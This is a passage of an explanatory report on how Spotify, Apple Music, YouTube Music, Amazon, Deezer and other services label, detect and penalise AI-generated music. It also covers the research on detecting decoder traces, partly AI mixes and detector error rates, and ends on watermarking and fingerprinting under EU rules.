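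### Spotify's credits and its AI Persona badge

Spotify had its own system before the coalition announced anything. In September 2025 it adopted an industry standard for disclosing AI use, and on 16 April 2026 the resulting "AI Credits" began appearing in the song credits on its mobile app. Interspace Music, a music-industry vendor, lists five areas in which an artist can declare AI: vocals, instrumentation, composition, lyrics and post-production.

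These credits are more detailed than the July labels and also cover AI-written words and tunes, but they are easier to miss.

Luminate's *How Music Streaming Services Are Managing AI Content* notes that Spotify is leading development of the DDEX standard for AI disclosure but leaves disclosure optional on its own service. Luminate suggests that services could require declarations and verify them with detection software. In August, Spotify still relied on voluntary declarations for its credits.

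On 11 August Spotify announced a much more visible mark, the "AI Persona" badge, for profiles that present an AI-generated person as a real artist, as Velvet Sundown's did. Spotify said the badge concerns the artist's public identity, not how the music was made.

Artists could declare themselves AI Personas from the day of the announcement, and Spotify scheduled the badges to appear from mid-September. Spotify also checks profiles for names, identities or images that seem to come from generative AI, according to Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists*. It notifies the owners of profiles it suspects, and they can appeal. Listeners can find out whether the artist chose the badge or Spotify applied it. Carman (2026), in *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they’re humans or AI*, reported that users would be able to flag suspicious profiles, a feature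 that Michigan Public described as coming later.

Spotify stops recommending a badged artist's music and keeps it out of its algorithmic and editorial playlists, so people will find it only if they search for it or follow the artist.

An undeclared AI Persona loses its recommendations only if Spotify identifies it, and Spotify doesn't seem to have announced any extra penalty for not declaring. Some artists will declare anyway because they want listeners to see that they chose the badge. For the rest, the scheme depends on how well Spotify's reviewers identify them.

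It is easier to establish whether an artist is a real person than how a song was made. A real band usually leaves traces such as concerts, old photographs and former classmates. Spotify has said that it can help settle clearly whether a profile represents an actual human, whereas artists use AI in their music in many different ways. Since April it has given verification badges to artists whose identity it has confirmed. The badges remove some of the ambiguity of a missing label, because they show that a profile has passed a check. A profile without a badge may not have been checked.

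A real person can release AI music, and music made by people can be released under an invented artist's name. The table compares the badge with the July labels in four hypothetical cases.

| Artist profile and recording | AI Persona badge | July label |
|---|---|---|
| Invented singer with a lifelike AI photo; songs made entirely with Suno | Yes | AI-Generated |
| Real person under their own name; songs made entirely with Suno | No | AI-Generated |
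| Real band that shows AI photos of invented members; no AI in the music | Yes | None |
| Cartoon mascot; songs made entirely with Suno | Probably not | AI-Generated |

Josh Fawaz's cover of "Like a Prayer" is close to the second case. Fawaz is a real person, so the badge wouldn't apply to a profile that presents him as himself, even though AI generated the recording's vocals and drums. Xania Monet is harder to classify because Telisha Jones, a real poet, writes the words, but the singer the public sees is artificial, and Spotify's stated test concerns what the public sees.

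Spotify said it would look for profiles that appear to represent "photorealistic AI-generated identities", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Apple Music to slap AI labels on Suno tracks*. Someone with a thousand Suno songs and an invented singer may therefore be able to avoid the badge by replacing the singer's photorealistic picture with a cartoon. The songs would then stay in recommendations without any change to the music.

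The badge could also mislead people about the songs. It appears on the profile and in search results, but also in playlist track listings, very close to where the coalition wanted its own icons. Someone who sees "AI" beside a title in a playlist will probably assume it describes the track.

### Apple Music's compulsory tags

In March, Apple Music introduced Transparency Tags, which listeners couldn't see. Record companies and distributors could attach them to a track, its composition, its artwork and its music video. Apple compared the tags to genres and credits, as AppleInsider reported, and let the companies decide what counted as AI.

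On 20 August Apple told its partners by email that it would make the tags visible later in the year as "Made With AI" labels, and that content providers "will be required" to tag anything in which AI created "a material portion". Music Business Worldwide printed the full email. Apple didn't mention the July labels in it, although the trade bodies of many of the recipients had introduced them only six weeks earlier.

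Apple gave no launch date for the labels, and it is unclear whether listeners could see them by early December. Apple also did not say whether the requirement would start before the labels appeared, according to The Next Web. Distributors had reason to prepare in August, but Apple had not told them when untagged tracks would start to break its rules.

Apple also had not told them exactly which tracks need a tag. Its one definition covers "AI-platform-generated" content, meaning anything "primarily derived from a generative AI service". Complete Music Update's *Apple Music to start labelling tracks ‘Made With AI’* (2026) called that phrase "very much open to interpretation". The definition covers a song downloaded from Suno, but it doesn't settle a case like "Harbour Lights", where people made most of the music. The question there is whether a backing choir amounts to a material portion, and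 the singer could say no in good faith and avoid the label.

Apple hasn't published a penalty for leaving out a tag or said whether it will check untagged tracks. But Oliver Schusser told Billboard in April that Apple had built software to identify AI-made music and the model that made it. When Billboard asked why Apple still let record companies declare AI use themselves, Schusser replied that every record company was delivering AI music and "they might not know about it", and that they needed to develop their own detection tools.

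In August Apple gave partners a different reason for relying on them, saying they are "best positioned to know how their content was created". The two statements don't fit together well. If a producer uses Suno without telling the record company, making the tag compulsory won't help the company find out. The track would then go out unlabelled on a service whose own software might have detected the use of AI.

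A kinder interpretation is that Apple wants the requirement to push record companies to ask their producers more questions. Apple also avoids the risk of wrongly labelling a human musician's work based on a scan. But it could still use the software privately and query suspicious deliveries before they go live, as some distributors do. It could also charge a fee for each undeclared Suno track, smaller than the streaming fraud penalties it doubled in January. That would give distributors a reason to check, which they currently lack.

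Even if every supplier declared its AI use accurately, Apple's label would not match either July label. Any recording that qualifies for AI-Generated should get "Made With AI", since an AI lead vocal or key instrumental part is surely material. Some AI-Assisted recordings would get it too, depending on what each supplier thinks "material" means. Because the tags also cover composition and artwork, some music that needs no July label will have a tag. The Next Web reports that Apple will apply its single label to anything a supplier tags. Unless Apple shows which of the four tags is responsible, an album of human recordings with an AI-generated cover could look the same as an album made with Suno.

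Apple couldn't easily convert its tags into the July labels later, because a tag on the track apparently doesn't record whether AI made the lead vocal or the strings.

### YouTube Music's label and its payments

YouTube Music has come closest to adopting one of the July labels, though under another name. On 14 October it announced a label for songs "created primarily using generative AI", according to *YouTube Music rolling out AI labels in the Now Playing screen* (Li, 2026). YouTube's example was a song whose composition and vocals both came from a generative model. The July AI-Generated label likewise applies when AI made the "primary portion" of a recording's creative elements.

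YouTube can apply its label based on either a declaration or detection. It said it would identify the songs with its own tools and by working with music partners (McNeal, 2026, *Hate AI songs?*), presumably the record companies and distributors that deliver the recordings. Among the four services, this is the only mark for recordings that doesn't depend entirely on what a supplier chooses to declare.

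The label appears on the player screen, and tapping it opens an explanation such as "This audio was altered or fully generated using AI." That wording is vaguer than YouTube's rule, which covers only songs that are mainly AI, because "altered" could also describe a human recording with a little AI in it. McNeal noted that songs with minimal AI use could go unlabelled, and YouTube has no equivalent of AI-Assisted.

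The two definitions also differ over what "primarily" includes. YouTube's example includes the composition, which is not a factor in the July labels. The coalition treats an AI lead vocal as sufficient by itself, while YouTube's example has AI vocals on an AI composition. A recording of a human band playing its own song behind an AI singer is clearly AI-Generated under the July wording, but might or might not be under YouTube Music's.

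YouTube has said that the new label follows principles it introduced for videos in May. Those principles already covered music. In October, YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* told anyone uploading a video to declare AI-generated music if the music is the main focus, and said the rule could include content made only partly with AI. YouTube may add a label itself if the uploader used YouTube's own AI tools, if the file contains C2PA metadata (a signed record of a file's origin that some AI software attaches), or if YouTube's detection systems classify the content as AI-generated or AI-altered.

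Uploaders can usually remove a label applied by the detection systems by answering "No" to the question about AI use. This lets musicians fix a mistaken label without waiting for an appeal, but it also lets dishonest uploaders remove a correct one. The label is permanent only if it came from YouTube's own tools, C2PA metadata or a manual review. It isn't clear whether distributors can remove labels from tracks on YouTube Music in the same way.

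Unlike Apple, YouTube has penalties for creators who "consistently" fail to disclose AI use. They risk a manually applied label, removal of their content or suspension from the YouTube Partner Programme, through which creators earn money from their videos. The word "consistently" presumably means that a first false answer has few consequences, but somebody who uploads hundreds of Suno songs to one account and denies using AI in any of them risks these penalties.

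Until recently, YouTube did not directly penalize uploaders for truthfully disclosing AI use. On 4 December, Waleed Diab, who runs YouTube's business with the record industry, wrote in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* (2026) that YouTube was starting to exclude fully AI-generated tracks from its music subscription payouts. The company said it wanted to reduce the spread of "low quality tracks generated by AI", according to Stereogum's *YouTube Demonetizes AI Music* (2026), which also noted that TIDAL had banned AI music altogether the month before.

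The two policies don't strictly contradict each other. EconoTimes' *YouTube Tightens Subscription-Payout Rules for Fully AI-Generated Music* (2026) notes that the exclusion applies to subscription payments and doesn't by itself determine whether the music can earn money in other ways, such as advertising. It adds that partly AI music may stay eligible if people contributed to it. Still, someone who makes songs entirely with Suno now loses subscription income by disclosing it.

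How much other musicians would gain from this depends on how often people play AI tracks, which YouTube doesn't seem to have published. Luminate says that YouTube Music, like Spotify and Apple Music, divides royalties in proportion to plays. If fully AI tracks had 0.5% of plays, the maximum on Apple Music, excluding them would raise everyone else's payments by about 0.5%. A musician who earns $1,000 a year from YouTube subscriptions would get another $5. At 3%, the top of Deezer's range, they would get about $31. Uploaders of fully AI tracks would lose all their subscription income from those tracks.

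That uploader now has the same reason not to disclose AI use as someone running an AI Persona on Spotify, so labeling has to rely mostly on detection. The exclusion also makes payment depend on whether a song is "fully" or "primarily" AI-made. A mostly AI-made song with one human guitar part might get the label and still earn money, so uploaders may start adding a small human part or claiming to have added one.

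The payments may matter more to record companies than the icon. Michael Nash of Universal called the exclusion "a very meaningful step" in a comment that YouTube published with the announcement. He also welcomed a new tool that searches YouTube for AI imitations of a participating artist's singing voice. The artist can then request the video's removal or leave it up. Neither measure uses the July labels, which can't show that a voice is an imitation.

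### Amazon Music

Amazon Music had not announced an AI labelling policy by late August, according to The Next Web. RAIN News' *How the biggest music streamers handle AI content*, an August comparison of six services, also found no published Amazon rule on disclosure. RAIN News said it used GPT to help with the research, so its findings would be weak evidence alone, but the two outlets agree on this point. RAIN News also reported that Amazon removes some AI music after upload but doesn't screen for it during upload.

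The closest Amazon has come to responding to the July labels is DIMA's statement that month, made on behalf of all its members. Amazon might seem the best candidate to adopt the labels, since it has no policy or existing badge to replace and could use the coalition's two icons unchanged. It may also already receive AI data from distributors that fill in the DDEX fields for other services.

### One song on every service

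The table compares the marks with the July labels. YouTube has two rows because its rule for uploaded videos has a lower threshold than its label for songs.

| Mark | What it marks | Threshold | Who supplies the information | Match with a July label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotify AI Credits | AI's contribution to a track, by area | AI performed a whole role | Artist, through a record company or distributor | None; more detailed but with no overall category |
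| Spotify AI Persona | An artist's profile | A photorealistic AI-generated identity | Artist, or Spotify's own review | None; it doesn't describe recordings |
| Apple Music "Made With AI" (promised for late 2026) | A track, composition, artwork or video | AI created a "material portion" | Record company or distributor | Covers AI-Generated and some AI-Assisted recordings |
| YouTube Music AI label | A song | "Primarily" generative AI | Music partners and YouTube's own tools | Close to AI-Generated |
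| YouTube AI label on uploaded videos | A video, including one that is mainly AI music | Fully or partly AI | Uploader, or YouTube's automatic checks | Covers both labels |
| Amazon Music | No mark announced by late August | None | Nobody | None |

Suppose the singer of "Harbour Lights" makes a second version of the song. She wrote it and sings it, but she generates the guitar, bass and drums with AI instead of having her friends play them. The July label for this version is AI-Generated, because AI made key instrumental performances.

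Her distributor will probably describe the track more mildly. LabelGrid gives a very similar example in its guide, an AI-generated beat under an otherwise human performance, and tells the artist to choose "AI generated material portions". That becomes "Partly" in the DDEX message, and LabelGrid would still deliver the song to nearly all services.

On Spotify, the song can have an AI credit for instrumentation because AI performed that role entirely. Listeners will find it in the credits on their phones. The singer is a real person with a real photograph, so she gets no AI Persona badge and Spotify can keep recommending her music.

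Apple requires a tag because three AI-generated instruments are a material portion of a recording on any sensible reading. Once Apple shows its labels, the song should be labeled "Made With AI". Listeners won't be able to tell from the label that she wrote the song or that the voice is hers.

Her song probably gets no label on YouTube Music, since YouTube's example of a mainly AI song has an AI composition and AI vocals, and hers has neither. It should also remain eligible for subscription payments, because it isn't fully AI. But if she uploads it to her own YouTube channel over a photograph of a harbour, she has to declare the AI-generated backing, because it is part of music that is the main focus of the video. The same recording could then have an AI label on YouTube but not on YouTube Music. It would have no label on Amazon Music, going by Amazon's position in August.

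If she declares nothing, the Spotify credit disappears, and so does Apple's label unless Apple decides to use its detection software. Nothing changes on Amazon Music. Of the four, only YouTube has committed to looking for undeclared AI in the recording, but on YouTube Music it looks for songs that are mainly AI, and hers probably isn't. YouTube might automatically label the video on her own channel, but she could most likely remove the label by answering "No".

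## Can detection tools find AI music that nobody declared, and who uses them?

If the singer of "Harbour Lights" leaves the AI question blank, software can still examine the finished recording. Detection tools are very good at finding songs made entirely by a generator they were built to recognize, but much worse at finding an AI choir behind a human singer.

### The traces a generator leaves

A typical music generator first produces a compressed code for the song, then uses a decoder to turn the code into sound. Deezer's researchers designed their detector to look for the traces that the decoder leaves, because they are similar in every style of music.

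Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025), in *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, took 25,000 human recordings from an open collection and ran each through nine decoders of the kinds that generators use. Each decoder produced a near-copy with the same notes and singers but with the decoder's traces added. They matched the recordings this way because software trained on, for example, human classical music and AI pop might learn to recognise classical music instead of those traces.

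They then trained a classifier on snippets of less than a second, and it sorted 99.8% of the test examples correctly. It also recognised 99.9% of snippets from 50 songs by MusicGen, a real generator that uses one of the nine decoders.

*Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (Dugelay, Barand and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same team, explains what such software can pick up. A decoder has to expand a few values per second into the 44,100 per second of a normal audio file, which it does in steps. A step that starts with f values per second and multiplies that rate by k leaves small peaks of energy at 0, f, 2f and so on, up to half the new rate. For example, if the last step goes from 11,025 values per second to 44,100, the peaks are at 0, 11,025 and 22,050 hertz. Several steps together produce a denser pattern of peaks.

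The pattern depends on the decoder's design, and retraining the same design on different music doesn't move the peaks. A detector can therefore average a track's frequencies over time, subtract the smooth part and compare the remaining peaks, which people usually can't hear, with known patterns. Because the patterns differ between generators, Deezer's tool can also identify which model made a song, according to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026).

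These peaks show that a decoder produced the sound, not necessarily that AI made the music. If people perform a song that a chatbot wrote, the recording has no such peaks, but the July labels don't cover the composition anyway. A human performance passed through a decoder does have them, as the researchers' training examples show. Some software for splitting a mix into voice and instruments has a similar design and may add similar traces, although this didn't seem to affect the experiments in *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music* (Rigaud, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues, 2026). ARIA treats such splitting as negligible, so a detector could in principle flag a recording that needs no label.

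### New generators and altered audio

Detectors often exceed 99% accuracy in tests where the AI songs are unaltered and come from generators the detectors were trained on. Dugelay and colleagues, a team from Deezer and the engineering school Centrale Lyon, also tested detectors outside these conditions. For Suno v5, the newest generator in the study, they used 5,000 AI songs and 5,000 human ones. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of AI songs a detector finds with the share of its flags that are correct.

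| Detector | Suno v3.5 | Udio | Suno v5 | Suno v5, altered audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Deezer design | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.008 |
| SpecTTTra, a public detector not trained on Suno v5 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.360 | 0.302 |
| New design | 0.995 | 0.990 | 0.998 | 0.732 |
| New design, trained on altered songs | 0.995 | 0.965 | 0.993 | 0.986 |

SpecTTTra did well on the Suno version it was trained on but poorly on a later one. Afchar and colleagues had found the same weakness when they trained a separate detector on each of their nine decoders. Each detector usually recognised audio from the same decoder at other settings, but almost none from a different decoder family.

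The last column is more worrying for anyone trying to catch people who hide their AI use, because a single simple alteration made the earlier Deezer design miss nearly every AI song. People also make such changes for innocent reasons, such as to fit a song to a video. The new design handles this alteration because it looks for the whole pattern of peaks, even when the pattern has moved. But Dugelay and colleagues designed it for only one type of alteration. It did less well on a second type, and they left several others untested.

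Most of these failures let AI music through. In Afchar and colleagues' tests, some alterations cut the detection rate for AI music from over 99% to a few per cent or less, while the detector still classified more than 99% of altered human recordings correctly. They concluded that it detects certain traces of AI generation and classifies everything else as human. A "human" result therefore means only that the detector found none of those traces.

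Developers can fix each gap once they know about it. Afchar and colleagues restored high accuracy by training on the alteration or decoder that had caused the errors, which they compared to updating antivirus software. Retraining the new design takes less than five minutes on an ordinary graphics card. Developers still need example songs from a new generator first, so detection lags behind new releases. Deezer says it can add practically any generator if it has examples, and that it has made "significant progress" on finding AI music without them, but it gives no figures for the second claim.

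*MusicDET* (2026) learns the statistical structure of real music, so it doesn't need examples from each generator. It did well on types of music missing from its training. The approach is promising for detecting music from new generators, but it may carry a greater risk of wrongly flagging musicians whose recordings are unusual, since those recordings could also depart from the learned pattern.

Deezer's count of AI uploads is probably a little low because it includes only the tracks its detector finds. Songs that people alter to escape detection won't appear in it.

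### How many human tracks a detector would get wrong

Deezer's April 2026 figures imply about 95,000 other tracks a day alongside the 75,000 fully AI-generated ones. Even a small error rate on those 95,000 would affect many musicians.

| Share of human tracks flagged by mistake | Human tracks flagged each day | Wrong flags as a share of all flags |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 950 | about 1 in 80 |
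| 0.1% | about 95 | about 1 in 800 |
| Deezer's figure, under 0.01% | fewer than 10 | less than about 1 in 8,000 |

Deezer says it wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 human tracks and misses about two in every 1,000 AI tracks. At April's volumes, that would mean up to 3,500 human tracks wrongly flagged a year and about 150 AI tracks missed a day. To reduce mistakes further, it tags albums rather than single tracks, presumably so that the decision doesn't rest on one track's result.

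These numbers are good if they are right, but they come from Deezer's own tests, as its research director, Manuel Moussallam, told TechRadar in *Deezer just gave Spotify a great opportunity*. Deezer hasn't published the size of the test, which matters a lot for an error this rare. When Rigaud and colleagues rebuilt a Deezer detector, it wrongly flagged none of roughly 7,500 human recordings. By the usual statistical rule, the true error rate could still be as high as one in 2,500. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 human recordings without a mistake. Deezer could easily run such a test on music from before AI generators existed, and may well have done so.

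The low error rate also supports the finding that nearly 57% of people who moved to Deezer in October had at least one AI track in their library. If each of them had 1,000 human-made tracks and errors were random, an error rate of 0.01% would leave about 10% of them with at least one of those tracks wrongly flagged. At 0.1%, the share would be 63%, and errors alone could explain the finding.

The same detector's flags are less trustworthy where AI music is rare. If a record company scanned 100,000 recordings from the 1990s, an error rate of 0.01% would produce about ten flags, all of them wrong.

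"Human tracks" can also be hard to define. Deezer's error rate is for "genuine human-made tracks", which presumably excludes recordings by people who used some AI. Some human tracks are harder to classify than others. *Distinguishing AI-Generated Music from Edited Audio as a Hard-Negative Robustness Task* (2026) treats heavily edited human songs as a difficult case that detectors should train on, because uploads often contain them.

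### Recordings that are only partly AI

When a producer mixes an AI part with human ones, the human parts can mask the decoder's traces. Rigaud and colleagues measured this with 150 songs that had separate vocal and accompaniment files. They ran one of the two through a decoder to imitate an AI part, mixed it with the other, and gave the result to a detector trained only on fully human and fully AI music.

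| Level of the AI part | AI vocals over human accompaniment: flagged | Human vocals over AI accompaniment: flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 12 decibels quieter than in the original mix | 12% | 97% |
| As in the original mix | 55% | 99% |
| 12 decibels louder | 89% | 100% |

The detector relies on high frequencies, where drums and cymbals are strong, so it detected nearly every AI accompaniment, even quiet ones. It missed almost half of the AI vocals at their normal level. In both cases it could only label the whole track as AI, which was wrong every time because only part of the track was AI.

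Garcia de la Cruz, López-Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *How Much AI Is in This Track?*, tried to estimate an amount instead. They defined it as

α = energy of the AI parts / energy of all the parts

where energy is roughly how strong the sound is. A fully human mix has an α of 0 and a fully AI mix has an α of 1. From 240 multitrack recordings they made 21,212 mixes with different combinations of human and imitated AI parts. An ordinary detector, more than 99% accurate on pure tracks, gave a typical score of about 0.05 when AI supplied less than half of the energy. It would have passed most of those mixes as human.

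Their own model, trained on mixes, was off by 0.076 on average. That is a big improvement, but it wouldn't help much with "Harbour Lights". If the choir supplies a tenth of the energy, α is 0.1, which is hard to distinguish from the scores of about 0.05 to 0.10 that the model gives fully human mixes.

Rigaud and colleagues' detector caught quiet AI accompaniments that Garcia de la Cruz and colleagues' detector would probably have missed. The results may differ because the teams used different detectors and decoder settings, and because an accompaniment includes the drums, which both teams found easy to detect. Garcia de la Cruz and colleagues also found guitar easy to detect, vocals harder and bass hardest.

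Identifying which part of a song is AI-generated is harder still. Rigaud and colleagues first used separation software to split the mix into voice and instruments, then tested each part. The detector wrongly flagged 94.7% of human vocals sung over an AI accompaniment, because traces of the accompaniment had spread into the separated voice. They then used the separation only to estimate how strong each part was at each moment, and combined that with the detector's result for the whole mix. This lowered the error rate on the same vocals to 26.2%, which is still far too high for a public label.

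Namballa, Rigaud and Hennequin (2026) made the method more fine-grained in *A Stem-Agnostic Approach to Hybrid AI Music Detection*. They divide a song into short overlapping segments and 32 frequency bands, estimate how likely each region is to be AI-generated, and compare the resulting map with where a given instrument is prominent. If the likely AI regions coincide with the guitar, the guitar is probably AI-generated. The same model can be applied to any instrument. It did well on vocals, drums and guitar but produced more false alarms on piano. On bass it did no better than chance, so they left bass out of the final version.

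All three teams imitated AI-generated parts by running human recordings through a decoder. No public collection of partly AI-generated songs from commercial services exists, according to Namballa and colleagues, so nobody has shown that these methods work on a real Suno vocal in a finished, mastered single. Garcia de la Cruz and colleagues add that their mixes lacked the processing a professional producer would apply.

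### Can a tool choose between the two July labels?

No published tool can reliably distinguish AI-Generated from AI-Assisted music under the July definitions. A detector can support the AI-Generated label when a known generator produced the whole song. When a recording mixes human and AI parts, the label depends on what each part does in the music, which none of these tools measures.

| Recording | July label | What present tools can establish |
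|---|---|---|
| Song made entirely with Suno | AI-Generated | That it is AI, if they know the generator and nobody has altered the file |
| Human band with an AI lead singer | AI-Generated | Sometimes that the vocals are AI |
| Human singer over AI guitar, bass and drums | AI-Generated | That AI is present; often that the drums and guitar are AI |
| "Harbour Lights", with its AI choir | AI-Assisted | Very little |
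| Human recording with an AI bass line | Depends on whether the bass is "key" | Almost nothing |

Measuring the amount of AI in a recording wouldn't solve this, because a soft AI lead vocal may make the recording AI-Generated while supplying only a small part of its energy. Loud AI strings and brass behind a human band may supply far more of the energy and still leave it AI-Assisted.

Checking each instrument comes closer to applying the definition, which depends on whether a lead vocal or key instrumental part is AI. But the separation software these teams used puts all the singing into one part. On "Harbour Lights" that part would contain a human lead and an AI choir, while Namballa and colleagues' model assumes that each part is wholly human or wholly AI. A tool might also flag a converted voice just as it would an invented singer, because the converted voice has probably passed through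 a decoder, but ARIA puts some converted voices under AI-Assisted.

A detection tool could still help someone check a declaration, which is a more realistic use than having it choose the label. If an artist declares only an AI choir and the tool finds strong traces of AI in the drums, the distributor can ask the artist about them.

### What streaming services do with detected tracks

Deezer acts on detection more openly than any other large service. It tags albums of fully AI-generated music, keeps the tracks out of recommendations and editorial playlists, and pays nothing for plays it judges fraudulent. Wendel reported in October that Deezer had detected more than 42 million AI tracks by the end of August and tagged over 14 million albums.

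Deezer had counted 13.4 million of those tracks in 2025. If the remaining 28.6 million or so had all arrived in the first eight months of 2026, Deezer would have received almost 120,000 a day, but it was receiving at most 90,000. The total therefore probably includes older tracks that Deezer found in its catalogue. If so, detection has a large advantage over declarations, because software can check a song from 2024 without anyone having to find the person who uploaded it.

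Besides being narrower than the July AI-Generated label, Deezer's tag covers a whole album, whereas the July labels apply to each track.

TIDAL announced in June that it would tag tracks it identified as fully AI-generated and stop paying royalties on them, according to Music Business Worldwide. Stereogum reported that TIDAL banned AI music altogether in November. Under the June policy, uploaders kept their royalties if their AI tracks escaped detection, so they could only lose money by declaring them.

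Reports differ on how Qobuz, a French service that specialises in high-quality audio, treats AI music. Music Business Worldwide reported that Qobuz announced its own detection system in February and planned to tag AI tracks and remove those that impersonate artists or manipulate plays. In August, Stereogum's *Apple Music Will Also Now Label AI-Generated Songs* (2026) listed Qobuz among the services that ban AI music entirely. Qobuz may have tightened its rules between February and August, but the first account is more specific and seems more likely to be accurate.

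Since January, Bandcamp, where fans buy music directly from artists, has banned music made "wholly or in substantial part" by AI and the use of AI to imitate other artists or their styles. It appears to rely on people reporting suspicious music and on staff reviewing it. The law firm CMS's *AI-Generated Music* (2026) considers this a notable weakness, given how few participants in the Ipsos test could identify AI songs. Reports can still catch an account with 60 albums and no history of concerts, but probably not a careful person who releases one AI album a year.

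Beatport, a download store for DJs, announced in August that it would ban fully AI-generated songs and tag AI-assisted ones, according to Stereogum. It is unclear how Beatport planned to enforce either rule. The tag would be harder to enforce than the ban, and it may matter more in dance music. If Beatport relies on detection software, it will miss many partly AI tracks and may wrongly ban others as fully AI. If it relies on declarations, producers will have a strong reason to call fully generated tracks "assisted" to avoid the ban.

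| Service | Policy on AI music | How it finds the music | What a mistake could cost a human musician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer | Tags fully AI music and stops recommending it | Its own detector | Recommendations, and possibly the track's place on the service |
| TIDAL | Tags and no royalties from June; a ban from November | Its own identification | Royalties, then removal |
| Qobuz | Tags; removes impersonation and manipulated plays | Its own detector | An unwanted tag |
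| Bandcamp | Bans music that is wholly or substantially AI | Apparently user reports and staff review | Removal |
| Beatport | Announced a ban on fully AI music and a tag for AI-assisted music | Unclear | Removal |

Apple labels songs "Made With AI" based on companies' disclosures, not on positive results from its in-house detector, according to MacRumors' *Apple Music to Label AI-Generated Songs*.

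### Deezer's customers and the July labels

Sacem, which collects royalties for songwriters and publishers in France, became the first customer for Deezer's detector in January 2026, and EJI, a Hungarian body that represents performers, followed in March, according to Music Business Worldwide's *After licensing its AI detection tech to the music industry*. Deezer says Billboard also uses the tool to identify AI-generated tracks in its charts.

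The tool fits EJI's needs better than Sacem's. EJI pays performers, and a recording generated entirely by AI has none. Sacem mainly needs to know who wrote the song, which traces of a decoder can't show. The tool would give the same kind of result for a songwriter who put their own words and tune into Suno as for someone who typed a single sentence.

Listeners can also check for undeclared AI music themselves, such as a Suno song that Spotify doesn't label. In June, Deezer released a free tool that scans playlists from about 20 services (Terroy, 2026, *Deezer launches free AI music detector for users of major streaming platforms*). Researchers at the University of Chicago, partly inspired by Deezer's work, made a free alternative called Quicksilver, which checks songs without uploading the audio to an outside server (UChicago News, *Is that song AI-generated?*). Few people will bother to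 scan their playlists, though, so these tools will inform fewer listeners than an icon next to a song's title would.

No service in the table and no maker of detection tools seems to have adopted the July labels by early December. TIDAL and Qobuz belong to DIMA, so its noncommittal July statement covered them. Deezer isn't among DIMA's listed members and doesn't appear to have commented on the proposal directly. Eleven days after the announcement, Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, called for the industry to "come together to create shared standards", but he didn't mention the two labels that the record industry had just proposed as a shared standard. Deezer's November survey was the best evidence yet for a two-label scheme, but the company used it to promote transparency in general.

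Deezer has practical reasons to hold back from the labeling scheme. Its software can't determine which tracks should be labeled AI-Assisted, so it would have to start relying on uploaders' declarations for that label. It could more easily add the AI-Generated icon to music it already tags. The industry could then compare those tracks with declarations on other services to see how many uploaders had disclosed their use of AI.

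### When the tag is wrong

If Deezer mistakenly tags a human musician's album as AI, the musician's reputation suffers and the songs drop out of recommendations. Once Deezer's planned filter arrives, users who switch it on won't find the songs in search results either. By making the songs harder to find, the tag could help leave an unknown artist without a single play for six months, at which point Deezer's July policy would allow it to delete the songs as unplayed AI tracks.

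Deezer's researchers listed recourse for wrongly accused artists among the open problems in *Detecting music deepfakes is easy but actually hard* (2024), before Deezer deployed the tool. Dugelay and colleagues warn that a false accusation can do "irreparable financial and reputational harm", and want a person to review the evidence before a service acts on it. Rigaud and colleagues ask for a way to appeal, especially when a mistake could cost an artist money.

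Deezer's July Q&A about the detector gives its error rates but no procedure for contesting a tag. An artist may be able to complain through a distributor, but a successful appeal there doesn't oblige Deezer to change its tag. Ways to contest a result are easier to find at Ditto, Spotify and YouTube, though some require much more of the musician than others.

Detectors based on peaks could make appeals fairer, because a reviewer can compare a track's pattern with that of the generator it supposedly came from. A musician who has never used Suno would then have specific evidence to dispute, rather than just a score of 97%. Afchar and colleagues also warn against reading such a score as the percentage of a song that is AI-generated.

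The hardest appeals will probably come from people who did use AI. For example, the second version of "Harbour Lights" has the singer's own words, tune and voice over AI guitar, bass and drums. If Deezer's tool behaves like the one Rigaud and colleagues tested, it will very likely flag the song as fully AI. Her project file would prove that she sang it, so the tag would be wrong by Deezer's own definition. But the song would still be AI-Generated under the July definitions.

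## Could watermarks and legal duties make declarations less important?

A company that runs a music generator can know for certain which songs its software made. Deezer has to look for traces of a decoder in the audio, but Suno could mark or log each song when generating it. Distributors and streaming services could then check uploads against these marks and logs, whatever the uploader declared. Since 2 August 2026, European Union law has required AI companies to mark the audio their systems generate, though generators already on the market had until 2 December.

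### How a generator can mark a song

The simplest mark is a note in the file's metadata saying that the audio came from AI. Anyone can remove it by converting or re-exporting the file, and this often happens by accident.

A watermark is part of the sound. In a classic design, the generator adds a secret pattern of tiny positive and negative changes, too quiet for people to hear. To look for it, software multiplies the audio by the same pattern, value by value, and adds up the results. In unmarked music the positive and negative products roughly cancel out, while in marked music they accumulate. Under ideal conditions,

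score = a√N

where a is the strength of the pattern relative to the music and N is the number of audio values checked. The score is the number of standard deviations by which the total exceeds what unmarked music would typically give. Ten seconds of audio contain 441,000 values, so a pattern at 1% of the music's level scores about 6.6. Fewer than one unmarked recording in a billion would reach that by chance.

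Real music doesn't fully fit the formula's assumptions, and newer systems use neural networks to write and read the mark. But the example shows why checking for a watermark could lead to far fewer false accusations against human musicians than using a detector that relies on traces. It also shows that speeding the song up slightly misaligns the pattern, so the software has to try many speeds to find it. File compression can damage a watermark too, because it discards sound that people can't hear, which is where the watermark is placed.

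With a fingerprint, the generator doesn't change the audio but stores a compact summary of it, such as the strongest frequencies at each moment. A distributor computes the same kind of summary for each upload and searches the generator's database for a match. Suno could fingerprint songs from 2024 if it has kept them, whereas it can't watermark files that people have already downloaded. However, the database has to cover every song the generator makes, including the many that nobody releases, and distributors need access to it.

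Serra, Araz and colleagues (2026) assessed these methods for the European Commission in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-generated Audio Content* and concluded that no single method meets all the requirements of EU law.

| Method | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Easy to add, and can carry details | People can strip or alter it |
| Watermark | Stays with the audio | May not survive changes to the audio; different generators' marks may need different software |
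| Fingerprint | Recognises songs in its database | Misses new or modified songs |
| Detection from the audio alone | Needs no help from the generator | Struggles with unfamiliar generators and manipulated audio |

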